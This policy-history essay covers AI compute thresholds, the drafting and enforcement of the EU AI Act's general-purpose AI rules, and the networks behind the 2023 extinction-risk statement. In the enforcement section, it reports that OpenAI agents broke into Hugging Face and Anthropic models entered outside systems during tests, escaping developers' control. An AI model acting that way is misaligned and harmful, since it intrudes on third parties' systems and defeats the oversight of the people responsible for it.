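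Several people had developed these points before ChatGPT. In 2018 Tim Hwang examined how chips and their supply chains might shape AI's effects on society. In 2020 a large group led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, recommended that a laboratory measure the computing power behind one of its projects in detail and report whether others could do the same. Saif Khan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied which parts of the supply chain for chips and chipmaking equipment the United States and its allies controlled. In 2021 Lennart Heim wrote a series of essays on computing power and the governance of advanced AI.

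This work explained why compute might be a good target for regulation, but it did not specify a numerical threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that there is little literature on thresholds. They cite four papers that suggested using thresholds, all from 2023 or 2024.

### The chip export controls of October 2022

The first big government action on AI computing power came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.

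To define a powerful chip, the department multiplied the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and fell just inside the rule. Within weeks Nvidia was selling China a version called the A800, with the same processing speed but a slower connection to other chips. A year later the department extended the rule to cover the A800. By 2023, people who had followed the episode knew that companies design products around a numerical limit.

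The controls had a different aim from most of the AI safety field's proposals. American officials wanted to keep China's armed forces and security services from using the chips, and did not consider whether anyone's models were safe. It is still plausible that CSET influenced the controls. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked at the White House in 2021 and 2022, and its researchers had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. But defence officials had their own reasons to restrict chip sales, and the link between a particular CSET paper and the details of the rule is undocumented. The controls came before ChatGPT's release and show that concern about a military rival could be enough for a government to act on AI hardware.

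In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) combined the two uses of compute by extending export controls both to chips and to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The numbers and the arithmetic

The White House's 2023 executive order set three computing-power thresholds, and the EU's law sets one. The US thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined more suitable technical conditions.

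| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US order, AI models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer reports on training, security and safety tests |
| US order, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | The same |
| US order, computing clusters | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | Owner reports the cluster's existence, location and power |
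| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |

The cluster limit is a speed, while the others are total numbers of operations. Reporters often confused the two. CIO Dive and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* both described the limit for models as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, which would require a million clusters of the size set in the order. One such cluster running at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Real training runs leave much of a cluster's capacity unused, and at 40% efficiency the same number of operations would take about a month.

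Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token in training, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations. That is about three times the US threshold for biological models, a thirtieth of the EU threshold and a three-hundredth of the main US threshold.

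OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, a successor would reach the American threshold one year after GPT-4. If it doubled every six months, or fourfold each year, a successor would take about fourteen months.

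In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed that a developer rented Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and got 40% of their theoretical speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each chip would then do 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and 10²⁶ operations would take about 35 million chip-hours, or $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $10.4 million for the European threshold of 10²⁵. At the same prices, a developer could reach the limit for biological models for about $100,000.

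Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent $10 million on a training run. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so he was right about the number of models, though not necessarily the number of companies.

The US and EU also count computing power differently. The EU includes every activity meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and because companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the total. Their argument was fair in 2024, but developers have since used much more computing power in later stages of training to make models reason at length, and a rule that ignored those stages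 would now miss much of the total.

### Who chose 10²⁶ and 10²⁵

The US threshold appeared in public at least twice before the president signed the order containing it. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) suggested that one simple way for a law to define the models it covers would be to include any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". The paper estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more, but it did not recommend the number.

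The RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, was working on similar ideas under Matheny, who had become its chief executive in 2022. In April 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets a president direct private industry for national defence. His example for a training run was 10²⁷ "bit operations", a different unit from the ordinary operations used in the eventual threshold. If he counted one 16-bit operation as 16 bit operations, as the export controls do, the figure equals about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, which is three times the estimate for GPT-4 and a little over half the eventual threshold.

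On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, his colleague Jeff Alstott gave the Senate the threshold that the order later used. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Alstott had worked at the White House before he joined RAND.

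Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for section 4 of the order, which contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a hostile 2024 letter to Matheny from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, who overstated the match by saying that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments before release, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe model, whereas the order made companies report the results of their own tests.

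An administration official said at a briefing that the threshold was meant to miss current models and probably catch the next generation, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who was there (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). A senior official quoted by CIO Dive made the same point about current systems, but began with "My understanding is", which suggests that this official did not choose the threshold.

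Nobody has publicly said who chose the 10²⁶ threshold, or whether RAND took it from the July paper. The match between the three texts is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because anyone who accepted Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and wanted a round number that would exempt GPT-4 but cover its successor would have chosen 10²⁶. The evidence for the origin of the reporting system is much stronger, since Matheny had named the same law and two of the same targets (clusters and training runs) six months before the order used them. The origin of the lower threshold for biological models is also unknown, although Alstott's testimony emphasized the danger of AI-assisted pandemics.

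At the time, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the number an "arbitrary threshold". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month as the order, proposed starting at the level of existing models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. That would have given the government reports on real products from the first day.

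Even less is known about why the EU chose its threshold. The figure of 10²⁵ was already in the negotiators' compromise text of 6 December 2023, two days before the political deal, without explanation or attribution. Commenting the day after the deal, the German law professor Hacker (2023) thought the threshold was too high. As far as he knew, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models were above it. If the negotiators wanted to cover the best models already on sale, 10²⁵ would have made sense, because GPT-4's training compute fell between that figure and the US threshold of 10²⁶.

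The early work on compute therefore probably influenced what governments measured more than where they set the limit. They had other measures to choose from, such as the number of parameters. Matheny also suggested a limit of 100 billion parameters, and the order's definition of a dual-use model mentions "tens of billions." Without a decade of data and several years of argument about compute, governments might have relied on parameter counts alone, which are a worse measure because a developer can make a smaller model much more capable by training it on more text.

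### The dispute over what compute measures

Heim and Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for compute thresholds. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, so they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model. The safeguards required would depend on the test results.

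They argue that a measure used as a first filter must be inexpensive to obtain and available early. Compute meets both conditions. Developers can estimate it before training, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing a customer's secrets. It also tends to spare small firms and universities, which cannot afford large training runs. Test results and risk estimates are better indicators of danger but come too late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. User numbers are available even later.

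Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research division of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in a July 2024 paper. KSL quotes her as writing that there is "no clear scientific support" for using computing power as a proxy for risk, and that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the existing rules.

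Defenders of computing-power thresholds as a first filter have a point. The American order asked developers for information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and did not ban them. If the filter catches some harmless models, their developers only have to do some paperwork. But this defense is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because they get no closer scrutiny.

Such misses become more likely as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10²⁶-operation model from October 2023 with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain and may not hold for every skill, but the downward trend in compute needed is hard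 to dispute.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on California's draft report on frontier AI, raised two other problems. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. In inference scaling, a model uses more compute each time it answers a question, which does not count as training compute.

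Some companies might stay below a computing-power threshold on purpose. Kaushik, an expert whom Henshall interviewed, thought this likely if reporting to the government put trade secrets at risk. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker, and therefore less dangerous, model. That is true if the developer's methods stay the same, but a threshold also gives developers a reason to look for better methods.

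In July 2023, Anderljung and his co-authors suggested a threshold that would fall automatically, using a formula based on how new models perform in standard tests, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. They also noted that someone could download a free model trained with slightly less computing power than the threshold, then train it further until it crossed. Neither the American order nor the EU Act included such a formula, although both let officials change the threshold.

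It is unclear whether a threshold should fall over time. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise it: cheaper computing brings smaller companies into scope, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. A regulator concerned about what models can do will want to lower the threshold each year, while one who wants to watch only a few leading companies will want to raise it. The EU's threshold now covers dozens of models, so the Commission will have to choose soon.

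Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said in the KSL article that thresholds were "sort of the best thing we have", and that their faults were a poor argument for doing nothing. His argument was a reasonable defence of a reporting requirement in 2024, but it would be a weak one for a rule that treated every model below the threshold as safe.

### The thresholds after Biden's order

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, before its main threshold of 10²⁶ operations could be tested. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found no known model above the threshold in February, nearly two years after GPT-4's release, so the gap between GPT-4 and the threshold took longer to close than simple extrapolation implied. Epoch later estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released that month, had used several times 10²⁶ operations. The order had also required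 companies to report planned training runs, and the government may have learned of some this way.

Models passed the biological limit sooner. In June 2024, the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced a protein model called ESM3 and said its training had used about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the limit.

The order's main threshold remains in use in California law, although the order itself has been revoked. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses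 the same 10²⁶ threshold.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as a standard for additional scrutiny. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, adds a test of company size, so its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. New York's RAISE Act, not yet in effect, also uses 10²⁶.

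The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations also still applies. Compute thresholds therefore count as "still in force" in Europe and California, but only as "built in" for Biden's order. Work from before ChatGPT gets credit only for the idea of measuring models by computing power, because the earliest known use of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as a threshold is from July 2023.

The federal government has since moved from measuring compute to testing capabilities. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, NIST and other bodies 60 days to set up classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Such tests can catch a capable model trained with too little compute to reach a threshold. But officials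 can run them only after a model has been trained, and because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check where the limit is.

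## The general-purpose AI clause in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, gave these developers no duties. When ChatGPT came out, campaigners and national governments had already been arguing for more than a year about whether the law should cover models like the one behind it.

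The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's text.

### The gap in the 2021 draft

The Commission sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use a provider had in mind when putting a system on the market. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, liken the later attempt to fit general-purpose systems into this scheme to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

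Suppose a small company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of GPT-3. Because the tool has a high-risk purpose, the company must document the tool's data, manage its risks and prove its accuracy. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and knows what data went into it, but has no duties because the model it sells has no particular purpose. The small company lacks the information it needs to fulfil its duties, and a fault in the model can spread to every product built on it.

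The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later organised the pause letter, raised the problem in the Commission's public consultation. In the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, Brakel used GPT-3 as an example and asked for assessments to cover all of a system's intended uses. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) made a broader point six days later in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They warned that the way the law identified high-risk systems might have to change as the technology did.

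### From exemption to inclusion

The Council's first response was instead an explicit exemption for general-purpose systems, which the proposed law had overlooked. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which held the presidency, circulated a draft with a new Article 52a. Under it, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any duty, and whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would count as its provider. According to the explanatory text reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), such systems had no intended purpose as the law defined the term.

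In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* proposed a new Article 4a with duties for providers of general-purpose systems. The institute pointed out that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had already included a version of the idea in a draft opinion.

France took over the presidency in January 2022, and on 13 May it replaced Slovenia's article with three new ones, numbered 4a to 4c. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) contains the full text. The French articles based a provider's obligations on how its system might be used instead of its intended purpose. If customers might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, or as part of a high-risk product, its provider would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems. These covered risk management,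 training data, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider would check its own compliance, keep the documents for ten years, and give the companies building on its system the information they needed.

France also exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any provider that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI could therefore have tried to avoid the duties by adding a paragraph to its terms of use. To challenge this, a regulator would have had to dispute what the company expected its customers to do.

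The Future of Life Institute plausibly influenced France's change of position, but no published document establishes that it did. The French text came two months after the institute's paper and used the same article number for the same purpose. But any new article placed after Article 4 would be called 4a, and the presidency gave its own reason for the change, which was to divide duties more fairly between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them. Member states had also discussed the Slovenian draft in detail in January.

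Campaigners kept pushing for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In June, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that excluding these systems endangered safety and fundamental rights. Their two organisations usually had different concerns. On 25 October, ten organisations signed a letter asking for duties on providers that would apply before their systems reached the market. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), the signatories included the digital-rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. They argued that the few companies able to build such systems could afford to comply.

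Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made a similar case on 24 November, six days before ChatGPT's release. It warned that the proposals might leave small companies with the burden of compliance. It also observed that the definition covered ordinary cloud services for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, as well as famous models like GPT-3.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but the member states' ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November. The text kept France's definition almost word for word but was weaker in one important respect, because the requirements would no longer apply directly. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would first study the effects and then specify, in a separate legal act, how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose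 systems.

### What ChatGPT changed

Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so its members could take ChatGPT into account when writing it. They adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. Catelijne Muller, who leads the Dutch organisation ALLAI, told the German Bundestag that Parliament had proposed one definition for general-purpose AI and another for "foundation models", Stanford researchers' term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

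Parliament's rules for foundation models no longer depended on whether a customer might use the model for a high-risk purpose. Every provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test the model with help from independent experts, and register it in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

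The campaign for rules now extended far beyond the AI safety field. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* presents a brief by researchers including Amba Kak and Timnit Gebru, who are better known for work on discrimination and corporate power than on extinction risk. More than 50 people and institutions signed it. In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) recommended third-party assessments and an EU AI Office, and urged legislators to consider other kinds of general-purpose system besides ChatGPT.

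Companies lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose AI. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and that Microsoft and Google had also argued that the regulatory burden should fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes. Also in June 2023, more than 150 executives from firms such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed a letter warning that Parliament's text would harm European competitiveness.

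Before the negotiators' fourth meeting in October, they had still not settled the rules for foundation models. The Spanish presidency had no draft wording, only "potential landing zones", according to a note from the Council of the EU. Then the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper in November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate only how the models were used. France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting on 10 November over the issue.

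France led this resistance, although eighteen months earlier, in May 2022, it had written the clause that brought these systems into the law. At that time it had no large language-model company of its own to worry about. Mistral was founded in April 2023.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. They accepted binding duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk", a category defined partly by training compute. The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Codes remained as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law, and developers who publish a model openly are exempt from some of the paperwork.

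### The 2022 clause beside the final law

| | French text, May 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A *system* that its provider intends for generally applicable functions | A *model* that shows significant generality and can perform many distinct tasks |
| What triggers the duties | Possible high-risk use | Being a general-purpose model; extra duties for systemic risk |
| Technical documentation | Required | Required |
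| Information for companies building on it | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | None | Required |
| Adversarial testing | Not specified | Required for systemic risk |
| Reports of serious incidents | Not among the listed duties | Required for systemic risk |
| Provider can opt out by excluding high-risk uses | Yes | No |
| Small companies | Exempt | Covered |
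| Open-source release | Covered | Partly exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Supervision | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

The final Act kept the term "general purpose" and the principle that the original developer has obligations to regulators and to the companies that build on its work. Most of the rest was new. The 2022 definition depended on what a provider intended, while the final one, quoted by the civil-liberties network Liberties, depends on whether a model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". That wording is close to Parliament's definition of a foundation model, and the copyright summary also came from Parliament.

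The change in the rules also changed supervision. National authorities could check a hiring tool, but in a late 2023 note, the presidency of the Council of the EU concluded that rules for models would need more centralised oversight, through the AI Office.

The difference between the two versions became more important when the EU delayed its high-risk rules, because the Council's 2022 clause borrowed its requirements from them. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU left the duties for general-purpose models in place. If the Council's clause had become law unchanged, OpenAI and its competitors would probably have no such duties today.

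### Would Parliament have acted anyway?

The case for the early clause rests on the fact that each EU institution negotiates from the text it has adopted. If the Council had still been defending Slovenia's exemption in 2023, the French, German and Italian governments could have insisted on it as the agreed position. But the Council had already accepted that providers of general-purpose systems should have duties, and its negotiators were arguing about how many. On this view, the campaigners of 2021 and 2022 got general-purpose AI into a bill that was already under negotiation, and the surge of attention after ChatGPT led to the substance of the rules. Leicht writes that safety advocates worked primarily to get these rules included. He calls their inclusion valuable but doubts that the advocates' wider strategy was worth its political downsides.

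But Parliament did not need the Council's permission to write its own position. Its members read about ChatGPT every day in the spring of 2023, and an AI law that ignored it would have looked absurd. Voss's draft opinion shows that at least one member had the idea of covering general-purpose AI before the surge in attention. The American case points the same way, since the White House imposed reporting duties on model developers within a year of ChatGPT's release even though no AI bill was close to passing. The clause also did little to restrain the three governments, which joined in the Council's position in December 2022 but rejected binding rules for models eleven months later.

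Parliament would therefore very likely have added rules for these models without the earlier clause. The clause probably helped keep the rules in the Act during the final negotiations, by making a complete exemption harder to defend, but nobody can say how much it helped. It had less effect on the rules' content.

The bill was more important than the clause. The Commission had proposed it to address product safety and fundamental rights, and it happened to be unfinished when ChatGPT appeared. A new proposal in 2023 would have taken years to pass, and by then several European governments were asking for less regulation. If the EU had finished the law in mid-2022, it might have left out general-purpose models altogether.

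The idea that the law should cover general-purpose systems counts as "still in force", but France's solution, which included a link to high-risk uses and an opt-out, did not get into the final Act. The steps from the Council's text to the law are fully documented, but the link between the campaigners and the Council is not.

### The code of practice

The final articles are short. For example, they require a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks but do not explain how. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk, who are asked to examine four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and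 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Signing the code is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove in another way that they do.

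The Commission could not punish anyone during the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. One set of requests for information covered safety, security, testing by outside experts and monitoring models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

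Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His date is more likely to be right, because he represents model providers and saw the process from their side, and 29 August was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

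By 11 September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. That day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also mentioned the power to withdraw or recall a model, the Act's most severe remedy. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise this power publicly in connection with particular incidents.

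In October the dispute turned to whether the Act covered these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

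The official's reading is appealing because the exemption makes little sense for a test that harms outsiders. But under that reading, a developer's duties begin only when it loses control, which is too late for duties meant to prevent that. The final Act may miss some of the most dangerous incidents because it depends on release, much as the 2021 draft missed general-purpose models because it depended on their purpose. A court may have to settle the question.

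Virkkunen had more questions for the two companies on 6 November: how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

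In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen describes requests for information as the first step and says an investigation could follow, though some newspapers called the requests an investigation. By late November the Commission had not announced a fine or a finding that either company had broken the law.

Some of the people who argued for these rules now work on enforcing them or monitor their enforcement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Cambridge response of 2021, chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Uuk still writes for the Future of Life Institute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to European leaders in which three organisations call for full enforcement. The organisations object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and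 ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

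## Academic networks and the 2023 statement on extinction risk

In January 2015, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI, attended a private conference in Puerto Rico. Other attendees included Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student and later the founder of ARC; Katja Grace, who went on to run the surveys of AI researchers; and all three founders of DeepMind.

Academic networks were also part of the groundwork, although officials could not copy them into a rule. Their most visible use after ChatGPT was to gather signatures. In May 2023, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

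### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute ran the 2015 conference with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded it, according to CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included sessions on jobs, law, how to build human-level AI, and an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself until it far surpasses people. The organisers barred journalists and didn't let anyone share another person's remarks without permission, which made it easier for company researchers to speak freely.

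A public letter followed on 11 January. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) summarised it as a call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 people had signed by then, including DeepMind's founders and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The letter was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction or ask anyone to stop doing anything.

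Two years later the institute held a follow-up meeting at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. Principle 21 is much more direct than the 2015 letter, calling for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 5,720 signatures, but the number is a poor measure of concern about extinction because people could have signed to support the principles on privacy or shared prosperity.

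Governments made little use of the Asilomar AI Principles after ChatGPT. In June 2023 a Californian legislator proposed a resolution to support all 23 principles as "guiding values", without creating any duties. The AGORA database's copy, State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), lists 30 November 2024 as the date of enactment. The resolution may never have passed, however, because the two-year legislative session ended that day and unfinished measures lapse when a session ends.

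University groups kept the network going between conferences. The best known were CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. Both sent people to Asilomar, and all three of CSER's founders spoke there, according to CSER (2017). These groups were small. In a 2023 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, someone who had worked at the Oxford institute recalled dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. They also credited *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the institute's Toby Ord, with preparing some United Nations staff for the subject, without naming them.

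Many people who attended the 2015 conference later signed the 2023 statement. Of the eleven scientists on the conference's organising committee, at least nine had signed by 2024. So had at least nine others from the group photograph, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later in 2015. This shows that the network lasted, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since people who accept an invitation to discuss an intelligence explosion are probably already interested. The network also did not include every important signatory, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom newspapers mentioned most, are not in the photograph.

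### A taboo among researchers

Most of these people had avoided the word "extinction" in public. David Krueger (2026), a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, explained why in testimony to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. He discovered deep learning in 2012 through Hinton's online lectures, began to worry that it could lead to superintelligent AI, and went to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but he said he found that hardly anyone was thinking about the issue. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

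A taboo like this can survive even when many people privately disagree with it. Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers at a conference are worried, but each of them thinks that only three or four others are. Nobody wants to look like a crank, so nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm everyone's low estimate. An anonymous survey can correct the estimate, but a public list of names can also show worried researchers which colleagues would be on their side. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, meaning that the experts would know about each other and everyone else would know it too.

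Krueger is also a campaigner. He now runs Evitable, an organisation that wants to end the race to superintelligence, and he testified alongside two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. But the 2022 AI Impacts survey supports part of his account, because it found that private concern was much more common than public statements suggested. It is harder to establish whether fear for careers explains the difference.

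### Hendrycks's preparations in 2022

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the Berkeley guidance for NIST. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which was founded in 2022. When someone on LessWrong asked in 2023 why the field had been so unprepared for public attention, he replied that he had expected it.

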